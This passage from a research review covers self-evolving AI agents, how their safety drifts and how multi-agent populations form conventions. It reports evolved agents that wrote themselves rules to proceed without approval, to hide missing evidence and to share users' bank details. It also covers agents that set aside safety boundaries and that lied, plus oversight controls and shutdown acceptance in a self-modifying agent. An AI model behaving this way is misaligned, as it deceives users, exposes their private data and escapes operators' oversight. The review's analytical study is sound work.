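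A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests tried during the search. Evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and their twins failed 833 (24.3%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the twin failed in 242. Self-evolution still made failure more common, but by about 8 percentage points instead of 44. The 8-point gap may still be somewhat high, because the search was designed to find tests that evolved agents would fail.

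The causal claim has a similar limit. When only the evolved agent failed, another language model judged whether an earlier update was responsible. The researchers checked how accurately their judges assessed safety and task completion, but report no such check for judgements about causes. Agents also vary from run to run, as shown by the 242 cases in which only the twin failed. Das and colleagues say that attributing a failure to a particular update would require a twin that differed from the evolved agent only in that update. They left this test for future work.

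Their best evidence about principles is what the agents wrote in their updates. After tasks in which users wanted complete paperwork, an agent running on Grok 4.3 told itself to always include the user's full insurance identifiers, and called this "a permanent standing instruction". It later put those identifiers and the user's bank details in a message to a friend about dinner. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 wrote that when a task needed approval, it should assume it had the usual authority to proceed. It also told itself to present reconstructed information confidently and not mention that evidence was missing.

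These rules conflict with norms of privacy, permission and honesty that many people hold, but the conflict isn't always clear in the tests. The user had asked the assistant to include her identifiers and bank details in that message, and some human assistants would have done so. The agent had stopped making a check that its twin still made. Whether it also departed from human norms depends on what people expect of an assistant in that position, which Das and colleagues didn't ask them.

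### Lost safety and new principles

An agent may refuse less often because it has lost a trained habit or because it has adopted a rule that overrides the habit. The results of Shao et al., Zhao et al. and Das et al. include examples of both, and a single safety score can't distinguish between them.

The clearest losses are in models that changed their own weights. The computer-use agent stopped avoiding phishing sites because its training rewarded other skills and did nothing to maintain this one. It had not learned a new rule in favour of phishing. Hoy and colleagues found similar drift in evolved weights.

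Memory is different because it leaves the original model unchanged. Zhao's agents returned to roughly their earlier behaviour when other text replaced the experience, so the trained tendency to refuse had survived and the stored examples had outweighed it. The bias towards action is a stable tendency that no designer wrote, so it fits the broad definition of an emergent principle. But it has no moral content of its own, because the same bias leads an agent to complete both harmful and harmless tasks.

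The refund rule and the standing instructions in SEABench are better examples of new principles. Each is a rule for a class of cases that the agent drew from its own interpretation of its results and then followed in new situations. Most began as sensible advice. Complete identifiers belong on an insurance form, for example, and the mistake was dropping the conditions under which the advice was good. Models in the Deep Value Benchmark had similar trouble working out which feature of an example mattered.

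Das and colleagues also studied the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5 in 480 runs, half of them by evolved agents. The share of runs in which the agent recognised a safety boundary and then set it aside rose from 20.8% before evolution to 39.2% afterwards. This suggests that the agent's priorities changed, because it still knew the norm. But agents also became worse at noticing problems, and the share of runs in which they identified unsupported claims fell from 24.6% to 11.2%. The researchers had selected these cases for failure, so the percentages would probably be different in ordinary use.

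Rules that are useful in one setting and harmful in another are hard to screen out when an agent first writes them. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards on self-updates halved the harmful updates that agents kept, from 12.4% to 6.2%. They also raised the share of improvements that agents missed from zero to 16.5%.

Ying's bidders could still recognise a lie, and they were willing to lie from the start, so neither description fits them well. Revision seems mainly to have made them lie more often and more effectively.

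### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

The evidence so far is that safety often declines. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, named after a social network for AI agents, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that there is a trilemma, in which a society of agents can't be closed to human input, continually self-evolving and reliably safe all at once.

The argument treats safety as a matter of probabilities. Let π* be the distribution of outputs that human standards would favour, and *P*ₜ the distribution that the society produces in round *t*. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that adds up over all possible outputs *z*:

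*D* = Σ π*(*z*) × log(π*(*z*) ÷ *P*ₜ(*z*))

If human standards put 99% of the probability on safe outputs, a society that produces safe outputs 90% of the time is at least 0.07 from those standards, and one that produces them half the time is at least 0.64 away.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. In a closed society, each round depends only on the state of the agents in the round before. Whatever they know about human standards, they knew at the start.
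2. Information about the standards therefore can't increase from one round to the next.
3. Agents learn from a limited sample of their own outputs, so rare kinds of safe output will sometimes be missing from the sample.
4. When such an output and everything similar to it are missing, training does nothing to maintain it, and its probability falls.
5. As safe outputs disappear, the distance from human standards grows.

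The second step is the information-theoretic core. It applies a theorem called the data processing inequality, which works like a rule about photocopies: a copy of a copy can't contain details that the first copy lacked. If Θₜ is the state of all the agents in round *t* and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, then

*I*(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π*; Θₜ)

This is correct, but the sign is "less than or equal to". The information may stay the same for ever, so the inequality alone doesn't prove any decline. Information also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a society that deliberately broke every human norm would need to know exactly what the norms were.

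The case for an actual decline depends on the later steps. The risk is real when a behaviour is rare and the sample is small. If one output in 1,000 is a particular kind of refusal and the agents learn from 1,000 samples, that refusal will be missing from 37% of rounds. With 10,000 samples, the figure falls to about 0.005%.

In the fourth step, Wang and colleagues assume that when an output and its neighbours are absent from the sample, the output's expected probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. They don't derive this from how neural networks learn. It may often be true, but training on one kind of text can also strengthen behaviour that looks unrelated to it. They also assume that human standards concentrate on a definite set of safe outputs, which leaves out disagreement among people.

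Their main theorem is also conditional. It applies to a society in which some important safe outputs have already become very rare, and doesn't show that every society reaches that stage. The corollary is that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards worse safety. The proof therefore doesn't show that safety always worsens, let alone that a safe, closed and self-evolving society is impossible.

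Wang and colleagues' definitions may allow an exception. A society can filter its outputs before learning from them, as long as the filter uses nothing from outside. Its builders could include a fixed rule at the start that discards unsafe outputs and keeps a high proportion of rare refusals in the training sample. The society would then stop losing those refusals, even with no further human input. Such a filter could be hard to write and might miss new dangers, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

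Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as a closed society and support the theory with posts in which agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism or discussed the destruction of human civilisation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that none of the site's viral phenomena began with an agent whose posting times clearly indicated that it was acting autonomously, and concluded that people had probably staged the religions and anti-human manifestos through their agents. The posts are therefore poor evidence about isolation, though they may reveal something about whether agents form shared norms.

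In their own, more relevant experiment, they ran two closed systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, the agents set each other questions and updated their weights. In the other, they discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers gave the agents 50 harmful requests disguised to get past their safety training, and scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

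The average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 in the system that updated its weights. It rose more slowly in the system with memory, but that system lost more accuracy on a test of truthfulness. The decline is real, but it began from an already poor starting point and was measured in one small model. Wang and colleagues also didn't run a matching system that received human corrections, so they can't tell whether isolation caused the decline or whether these methods of self-evolution would have caused it anyway, as they did for many of the agents Shao and Zhao tested.

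The data processing inequality does prove the narrower claim that agents in a society closed off from people can't learn anything about human norms that their starting models didn't already contain. If people came to think differently about the privacy of health records, for example, the agents would have no way to find out, and they could match human norms less well even if they never changed.

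## Can evolution be steered towards human norms?

Designers who want evolving agents to keep up with human norms have to supply those norms from outside. They have tried including norms in the fitness score, holding a statement of values fixed while everything else changes, and preventing an agent that rewrites itself from changing a few core principles. In these experiments the designers enforce the norms, whereas Chassang's farms had to enforce a norm on their trading partners themselves.

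### Selecting agents for following norms

Kumar's stability score rewarded building, survival and peace. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), instead scored agents on how well they followed a stated norm. They tested this early method, called EvolutionaryAgent, with models such as GPT-3.5. The agents live in a simulated town from 2000 to 2050, and the norm changes every decade. The norm for 2000 is to make good education available to all, for 2020 to put environmental sustainability first, and for 2040 to safeguard democratic institutions.

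Each agent has a personality, a career and an outlook on life. Every two simulated years, the program goes through these steps:

1. The agents, whose prompts state the current norm, make plans, talk to one another and answer ten questions about how they follow the norm.
2. An observer, usually GPT-3.5-Turbo, reads each agent's record and answers, gives a score from 1 to 7 and offers advice on how to do better.
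3. The agents with the lowest scores drop out.
4. Pairs of high-scoring agents produce offspring, which inherit each trait from one parent or the other.
5. A language model rewrites some of the offspring's traits. In one run with ten agents, half the population dropped out each time and the mutation rate was 80%.

Li and colleagues wrote the first norm and a vision of the final society, a democratic utopia without poverty. In principle, the norms in between are based on what successful agents do. In the main experiments, however, the researchers fixed every norm and question in advance so that others could repeat the runs. In three other runs, a model derived each new norm from the vision and the fittest agents' strategies. Sustainability, inclusion and shared technology recurred in these norms, but all three were already in the vision.

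When the norm changed, single agents that learned from feedback lost points because their memories suited the old norm. The evolving population's scores stayed fairly steady, and rose with the stronger models. Li and colleagues explain that a varied population is likely to include some agents that already suit the next norm, and larger populations tended to score higher. This is a reasonable argument for diversity, but the test was easy. None of the six norms reverses an earlier one, so an agent that cared about education in 2000 did not have to abandon that value in 2040.

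The design also makes it hard to tell how much selection contributed. The observer's advice could raise scores even if no agent were eliminated, and at high mutation rates much of each offspring comes from the model that rewrites it. A control without selection, like Pilgrim's, would separate these effects from the effect of selection.

The scores may reflect how well agents describe themselves. Under the 2040 norm, a "Quantum Reality Architect" that spoke of partnerships with local government scored 5 and survived. An "Augmented Reality Experience Designer" that offered virtual tours of government buildings and lessons in citizens' rights scored 3 and dropped out. Few people would see a moral difference between them. The observer is instructed to rely mainly on behaviour because agents may exaggerate, but behaviour in this town consists largely of plans that the agents write. The scale also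 has no grade for breaking a norm, since its lowest score is for conduct "somewhat" related to the norms.

Li and colleagues do not assume that the norms are good, and they warn that norms could become unethical unless people monitor them. If the norm were loyalty to a tyrant, the same procedure would select for it.

### A model that rewards itself

In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) removed the outside judge from training and replaced the usual human values of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They argue that those values may not be enough to guide much more capable systems. Their alternative, "Collective Agency", is the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". It has four aspects: knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the capacity to renew oneself and endure).

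The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1,000 planning tasks written by another model. For each task, gpt-oss-20b received a description of Collective Agency and wrote eight answers. It then scored each answer from 0, for misinformation, coercion or harm, to 5, for a transformative advance in all four aspects. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made the higher-scoring answers more likely, a form of self-evolution that involves no population of competing models. They left the description out of this last step so that the model would learn to pursue Collective Agency without being given the description.

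GPT-4.1 then compared answers from the trained and untrained models on 100 new tasks. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs with conflicting verdicts. It chose the trained model's answer 87.2% of the time. The trained model's scores on tests of mathematics, science and instruction following hardly changed.

The published example shows what GPT-4.1 was rewarding. The task was to plan how to digitise a community archive with unfamiliar software. Both models gave sensible plans that included a trial batch and written instructions for later volunteers. The trained model's plan also included asking the community which file formats it needed and inviting comments on a first batch. Many people would prefer that plan, but the example hardly tests a new ethical ideal. A harder case would make the model choose between power and benevolence, for example by letting it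 gain control of something at other people's expense.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that a model rewarding itself could reinforce its own drift in values and that the evaluation is partly circular. They plan to add human feedback. They leave to future work whether the training makes the model less honest or more harmful, so their results can't show whether the model moved closer to human norms or further away.

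### What a model's verdict is worth

A rising score in either experiment shows that the system got better at satisfying a judge. In EvolutionaryAgent, the judge applied norms that people had written, and Li and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores came close to those of human observers. That is some evidence of agreement with people, but the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo judged most of the runs. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model, but this is weaker evidence about human norms because GPT-4.1 applied the same definition of Collective Agency that the trained model had used to reward itself. The result shows that two models can apply the definition similarly.

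A judge can also give different verdicts on the same case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas typically vary from one sample to the next. Suppose two agents deserve scores of 5 and 4, and each score the judge gives has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The worse agent will get the higher score about 24% of the time. If the judge scores each agent four times and averages the results, this falls to about 8%.

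A consistent bias is harder to deal with, because averaging doesn't remove it. If a judge slightly prefers answers that mention the community, selection will favour such answers in every round, whether or not the agents do anything for the community.

Designers can avoid a judge if they can write the norm as a formula. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with ordinary reinforcement learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner nothing. Against a tit-for-tat player, a model rewarded only for its own points learned to defect. When Tennant and colleagues instead penalised it for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, it almost entirely stopped doing so. Rewarding it for both players' combined points, which are always 2 higher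 if it cooperates, taught it mutual cooperation. Some of the strategies carried over to other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the original to prove general learning. An evolutionary search could use the same formulas as fitness scores, though few human norms are this easy to write down.

### Holding values fixed

Designers can also leave the fitness score alone and fix the values. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested this in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, using agents that repeatedly improve a computer program. They based the values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values into four types. Openness to change is the opposite of conservation, and self-enhancement is the opposite of self-transcendence, which includes care for others.

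The researchers wrote a statement of about 135 words for each type and put it in the instructions of an agent running on Claude Opus 5. Each run had 15 sessions of up to half an hour. The agent began each session with the program saved in the previous session but no memory of earlier conversations, and the researchers restored the original values every time. The six tasks included packing circles into a square, matching product records, and playing the number game 2048 and a difficult version of Tetris. The researchers did ten runs per task for each set of values.

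One comparison group read only the sentence "You do not have any inherent values." Another read a placebo of similar length about birdsong, weather and evening light. After each run, a separate program tested the agent's work on cases the agent had never seen.

| Values | What the statement favours | Cliff's delta, all tasks | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | bold rewrites; no result is ever finished | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
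| Conservation | the smallest well-tested step; stop once a problem is solved | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Self-enhancement | beating the existing record and controlling the tools that do it | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Self-transcendence | the good of everyone affected, strangers included; taking only a fair share of a shared machine | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Placebo | nothing relevant to the task | −0.06 | 0.355 |

Cliff's delta is the chance that a run with the values scores higher than a run without them, minus the chance that it scores lower. Ignoring ties, +0.38 means runs with openness score higher in 69% of such comparisons, and −0.16 means runs with self-transcendence score higher in 42%. The *p* value is the share of random reshufflings of the labels that produce a difference in average scores at least as large as the observed one.

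A short statement of values can influence an agent's work through 15 rounds of self-improvement. In one task, agents had to draw a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Every agent with openness values ended up with a flexible search that could add or remove individual cells of the map, while every agent with conservation values kept a simpler search that worked column by column.

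But this is evidence about an approach to programming. It's less clear that the statement about caring for others led agents to follow its instruction to take no more than their share of a shared machine or budget. On 2048, runs with these values cost an average of $25.20 in model use, compared with $25.50 for runs with no values. On the Tetris task, they cost slightly more, $27.30 compared with $25.30.

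### What selection on the score would favour

Liang and colleagues suggest that future researchers could evolve the value statements themselves, selecting those that perform best. Suppose that each round paired agents at random and replaced the lower scorer in each pair with a copy of the higher scorer. If *x* is the share of agents with a given set of values and all the others have none, the share after one round is

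*x*(new) = *x* + δ × *x* × (1 − *x*)

where δ is Cliff's delta. With a delta of −0.16, self-transcendence would fall from 50% of the population to below 10% in 14 rounds. That would be an unintended loss, like the fall in accuracy in Pilgrim's token market.

However, the evidence for that difference is weak because the *p* values don't account for the number of comparisons. With five sets of instructions compared against no values, a common correction would require a *p* value below 0.01. Openness and conservation meet that threshold, but self-transcendence doesn't.

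Most of the disadvantage of self-transcendence values comes from the game 2048, where agents with these values averaged 78,627 points, compared with 126,177 for agents with no values (a delta of −0.88). On the other five tasks their average delta was slightly positive, about +0.08, and they did significantly better than agents with no values at packing circles. Agents given irrelevant text as a placebo also did significantly worse on 2048, so irrelevant text may be enough to lower an agent's score in that game.

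We also don't know whether caring about others caused the loss. The same statement included instructions to write programs that a person could follow and to use one rule for every case instead of adjusting the numbers case by case. Either instruction could make a game-playing program weaker. Agents that followed the advice about shared machines might also have written programs that used less than the one second of computing time allowed per game. A different statement of concern for others, without any advice on programming, might not have caused any loss.

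Agents in these tasks also gain nothing from showing concern for others. No customer returns because an agent treated them well, and no other agent refuses to work with a selfish one. The results are therefore a reasonable warning about selecting agents on technical scores alone, but we can learn little from them about markets where people can reward good treatment.

These results also don't show whether honesty would survive, because all the agents, including those with no values, had fixed rules against reporting unverified results, inventing evidence and weakening the tests that measured their work. Liang and colleagues note that a higher score doesn't make a value ethically better. The openness statement, for example, has almost no moral content.

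If makers stopped their agents from editing a value statement, selection couldn't remove it within that line of agents. But if customers chose between rival agents only by their scores, agents with a fixed value that lowered their scores would still lose customers. Selection would then act on the makers' decisions about which values to fix, instead of on the agents' edits.

### When agents may revise their values

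In a follow-up on the polygon task, Liang and colleagues let agents edit their own value statements in every session. The rules about honest testing stayed fixed.

| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
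| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

Only the changes in openness and conservation were larger than chance could easily explain. Openness lost some of its advantage and conservation recovered much of its loss, so the gap between the best and worst averages shrank by about two-thirds.

In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and that they tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents seem to have turned their values into working notes, much as Chassang's farms filled their constitutions with advice about seeds. The paper doesn't print any of the revised statements, so readers can't check whether the words about caring for strangers were kept. Even if they were, they could have lost their influence among pages of advice about polygons.

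The researchers conclude that people still need to design and review agents' values. They base this on scores, but the conservation values scored better after the agents revised them. The stronger reason for review is that agents allowed to edit a statement of values tended to use it for something other than stating values.

### Protecting a core of principles

An agent that can rewrite most of itself may still need some principles it can't remove. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can change its own code, tools and prompts. Each approved change becomes part of the system that does later work, but the agent can't delete or demote the first five principles of its constitution.

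| Protected principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| Agency | act as an agent and not a passive tool, but accept shutdown, rollback and replacement by the operator |
| Continuity | remain one entity with an unbroken history, and keep its core instructions whole |
| Meta-over-Patch | fix whole classes of error, not single symptoms |
| Immune Integrity | submit changes to itself for review by several models |
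| Self-Creation | rewrite its code, prompts and public identity, but leave the constitutional core alone |

Several controls protect this core. The program reloads the constitution for every task and blocks ordinary attempts to edit it. A panel of models reviews each proposed change against the constitution, and the program cancels the change if anyone alters it during the review. The operator's emergency stop and the spending limit work outside the agent, so they don't depend on its agreement.

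The core contains little about how to treat people. In the abridged version that Razzhigaev and colleagues publish, none of the five protected principles forbids harming or deceiving anyone. The principle closest to honesty, which requires the agent to base its claims on evidence, is outside the core. Protection can preserve a human norm only if someone has put that norm in the core, and this core mainly preserves the agent's way of working and the operator's control over the agent.

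The evidence that the protection works comes from a single deployment, an agent called Hope. By 6 August 2026, it had run for 161 days, dealt with about 3,600 people and made 1,085 changes to itself. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no record of it resisting shutdown, and report that reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of its attempted changes.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The record of no resistance would be stronger evidence if we knew how often operators had tried to stop the agent and how much it stood to lose. The reviewers blocked a high proportion of changes, so they weren't simply approving everything, but we don't know how many of those changes would have weakened a principle. Most could have been ordinary programming mistakes. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots and that they studied only one line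 of development. They had no similar agent without a protected core for comparison.

An agent's behavior may change even if its written principles are perfectly protected. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying agent could keep its constitution and pass familiar tests while no longer applying the principles to new cases. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise treats approving an update as only part of the problem, because the agent also has to remain safe as it stores and transforms what it has learned.

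*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a small experiment on this gap between words and conduct. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini began with a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive action, and let the agent collect memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated the agent's responses to five risky workplace decisions, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice or release an urgent software fix.

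The rating for decisiveness was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained:

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The agent's conduct also no longer fitted its own description. The rating for how well the two matched fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

The experiment used five tasks and a single model as judge, so the exact figure could easily change in a larger study. It also doesn't quite test a protected core, which would have prevented Tallam's edit. A closer test would keep the careful description fixed and let only the memories build up. Agents in Zhao's experiments became less safe after storing only harmless experience, which suggests the same might happen in this test. An agent's designers may therefore need to control what it remembers as well as what it can delete.

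## How can an emergent norm be told apart from a copied or forced one?

When every agent in a population follows the same rule, the agents may have learned it from human writing during training, or their situation may leave them only one sensible option. The rule is an emergent norm only if the agents hold one another to it, by treating those who follow it better than those who break it.

### A definition based on behaviour

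Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define a norm by three conditions:

1. Members of a community behave alike in some respect.
2. They keep this behaviour going by how they treat one another. They must be able to affect each other, each must have a stake in something, and others must be able to reward or punish them through that stake.
3. A different community in similar conditions could settle on a different behaviour.

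Here, an agent has a "stake" in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat, whether or not it has any feelings about it. Researchers can test each condition in people, animals or software.

| Test | What researchers do | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour become more uniform? | measure how much agents differ over time | there is no shared rule to explain |
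| Does the rule disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another? | remove their means of doing so | the environment produces the rule, or the agents copied it |
| Do repeated runs settle on different rules? | restart the population many times in similar conditions | the way the agents interact forces one outcome |

Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same water source, but this isn't a norm, because they would drink there even if none of them reacted to the others. The second test has an exception for rules that a community once enforced and its members have since internalised. If a behaviour doesn't depend on others' reactions, the test also can't show whether it was copied or forced by the environment. To find out, researchers would have to change the environment or use models with different training.

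Two examples that don't involve language models make the third test easier to understand. The first is trading firms, which compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The pressure is social, because a firm without competitors would have no reason to pay for the extra speed. But the same race develops in every market that processes orders continuously, and a firm that stayed slow would lose to the first one that got faster. Anagnou and Salge therefore classify high speed as a forced outcome.

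In the second example, Calvano and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices. Anagnou and Salge treat this variation as typical of a norm, though customers would object to this norm, as they would to the price-fixing Tian observed.

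The third condition is hard to reconcile with the argument for convergence. A rule that every population facing a given problem adopted would be the best possible evidence for convergence, but it wouldn't count as a norm under this definition. A ban on killing members of one's own group might fail the test for this reason, although most people would consider it a central moral norm.

The conflict is smaller when the environment determines the general rule but not the details. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which landowners and labourers shared the harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops, but it doesn't determine the size of each share. Evolved populations could likewise agree on a general duty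 to share but differ about how much. The third test is therefore better for finding conventions within a moral rule than for deciding whether the rule is a norm.

### Conformity copied from people

Anagnou and Salge apply the definition to two studies of language models. The first, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, adapts the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. A model reads a question that it can answer correctly on its own, followed by the same wrong answer from several other participants. The model then often gives the wrong answer too. It does so more often when the majority is larger or when the model is less confident in its own answer.

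This behaviour fails the second condition, even though it looks like a norm of going along with the group. The other participants are only lines of text, so they can't react to what the model says or do anything to it. The model has apparently learned from human writing to behave as though agreement mattered. Anagnou and Salge call such a tendency an "emulated stake" and the resulting behaviour an "emulated regularity", because people once enforced the behaviour on one another but the models never did.

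Training models to follow instructions reduced their conformity, sharply in Gemma-2 and Llama-3, which suggests that the tendency came from the earlier training on human text. Bito and colleagues also had models vote on questions with no correct answer. Five of six models conformed more when social pressure was greater, for example when votes were named instead of secret or would count in a performance review. The models therefore seem to have copied some of people's concern with being accepted, as well as the reasonable habit of trusting a majority.

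People reward models for preferred answers in post-training, so the models' behaviour was arguably socially maintained. Anagnou and Salge accept this, but point out that the rewards stop when training ends. A habit left over from training becomes a norm among the agents that later share it only if they begin to enforce it themselves.

### How a population agrees on a name

The second study is the best-known experiment on conventions among language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game. In the standard version:

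1. The researchers create 24 agents that all run on the same model. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models.
2. They pair two agents at random. Each picks a name from the same ten letters, listed in a new random order each time.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including both choices and the points it earned.
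5. The researchers pair agents again, and continue until everyone uses the same name.

Each agent is prompted to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a population, and no agent gets a reward for agreement across the whole group. Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so each loses 35 points per meeting on average (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). Once all the agents use the same name, each gains 100 points per meeting.

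Early agreement can hinder wider agreement, because one pair may settle on Q while another settles on M. Even so, populations of every model settled on a single name, and all but those of the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by about round 15. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did populations that chose among all 26 letters.

When agents could choose from the full alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents strongly preferred from the start. In the ten-letter game, which left out A, individual Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

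The researchers traced it in a simpler game with only two names, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memories chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with no preference. After one success it almost always repeated the name, and after one failure it almost always switched. After a second failure, the agent no longer treated the two names alike. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this make one name more common, so agents succeed with it more often and use it even more.

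The bias is "collective" in that an agent with an empty memory doesn't show it. But the researchers found its source by giving one agent particular memories and recording its choices, so it is at least partly visible in a single model. Safety tests that question a fresh model once would miss the bias, but they might catch it if they varied the model's history.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

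Once a population had settled on one of two names, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the other. If there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. As few as 2% of the population (about one agent in 48) could be enough with Llama 3, while Llama 2 could require 67%. It took more agents to overturn the name that populations tended to favour than to overturn the other. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured name without outside pressure.

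Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for the different models aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings instead of five. Still, they suggest that a few persistent agents could change a population's rules. But a letter is easy to give up, since any other works equally well. Agents might keep a rule longer if they had other reasons to follow it.

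### Is the naming convention a norm?

The shared name is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, because agents affect one another's scores and different runs can end with different names. They consider the third condition only weakly met, since some names win much more often than others. The second condition is also inferred from the game's design, because nobody tested whether a settled population would keep using the same name after the points were removed.

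Whether a norm is judged emergent can depend on the size of the population. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied eleven pairs of words and four models. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these records to simulate large populations. As a population grew, one word won more often, until it won every time. For example, GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at one size, 98% at a larger size and 100% at the largest.

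The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In larger populations, the convention fails the third test and counts as forced, although neither the payoffs nor the words have changed. Repeated interaction amplifies the model's own tendencies, and these force the convention. Interaction can also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

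A population that reaches the same rule in every run may therefore have found a good solution, or it may only reflect the bias of the model it runs on. Comparing models helps to separate the two. When the choice was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations chose "his", even though the individual models started with nearly identical tendencies. No feature of the game could explain that difference.

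Population size may have a different effect when agents form opinions than when they choose matching words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in populations of 20 to 500. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or rose slightly, while the models' bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. In larger groups, the opinion that is common at the start may therefore matter more than the model's own preference.

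### Did the agents already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the naming experiment may only reproduce material about such games from the models' training data. When they gave a model the prompt, its response identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid agreement.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which letter will win. The researchers also asked models whether the game had one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. An agent that rigidly followed the recommended strategy would stick to its first successful letter, and the population might never agree. If models were replaying a memorised ending, a committed minority wouldn't change the result.

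This is a good answer for the choice of letter. It is less convincing for the habits that make agreement possible (repeating what worked and copying a partner after a failure), because models could easily have learned those from human text. The convention can be new even if the agents copied the ability to form one.

Anagnou and Salge are concerned instead that the experimenters told the agents what to care about. The same is true of many other experiments, including the donor game, where Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximise their final wealth. These studies show that agents can sustain norms when given a goal, but not which norms they would form from concerns acquired in training.

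One such concern might work against people. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between products, research papers and films from descriptions written by people or by language models. The models had no points at stake, but they preferred the model-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If agents made many of the decisions in a market, sellers who wrote their own descriptions would lose business, and a preference that nobody intended could become a rule that sellers have to follow.

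### A large network with little socialisation

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seems a natural place to look for norms that no experimenter set up. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days to see whether taking part in the network changed how agents behaved, as living in a community changes people.

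The researchers found almost no sign of socialisation. An agent's later posts resembled its popular posts more than its unpopular ones only as much as they did when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Agents also didn't write more like another agent's post after commenting on it. The researchers published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received a valid recommendation. They conclude that a society of agents can grow very large without socialising its members.

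In Anagnou and Salge's terms, Moltbook's agents seem to have had no stake in votes, so others couldn't use votes to reward or punish them. But Li, Li and Zhou measured the meaning and wording of posts, so their method wouldn't detect the change if an agent learned to keep its promises but went on writing about the same topics.

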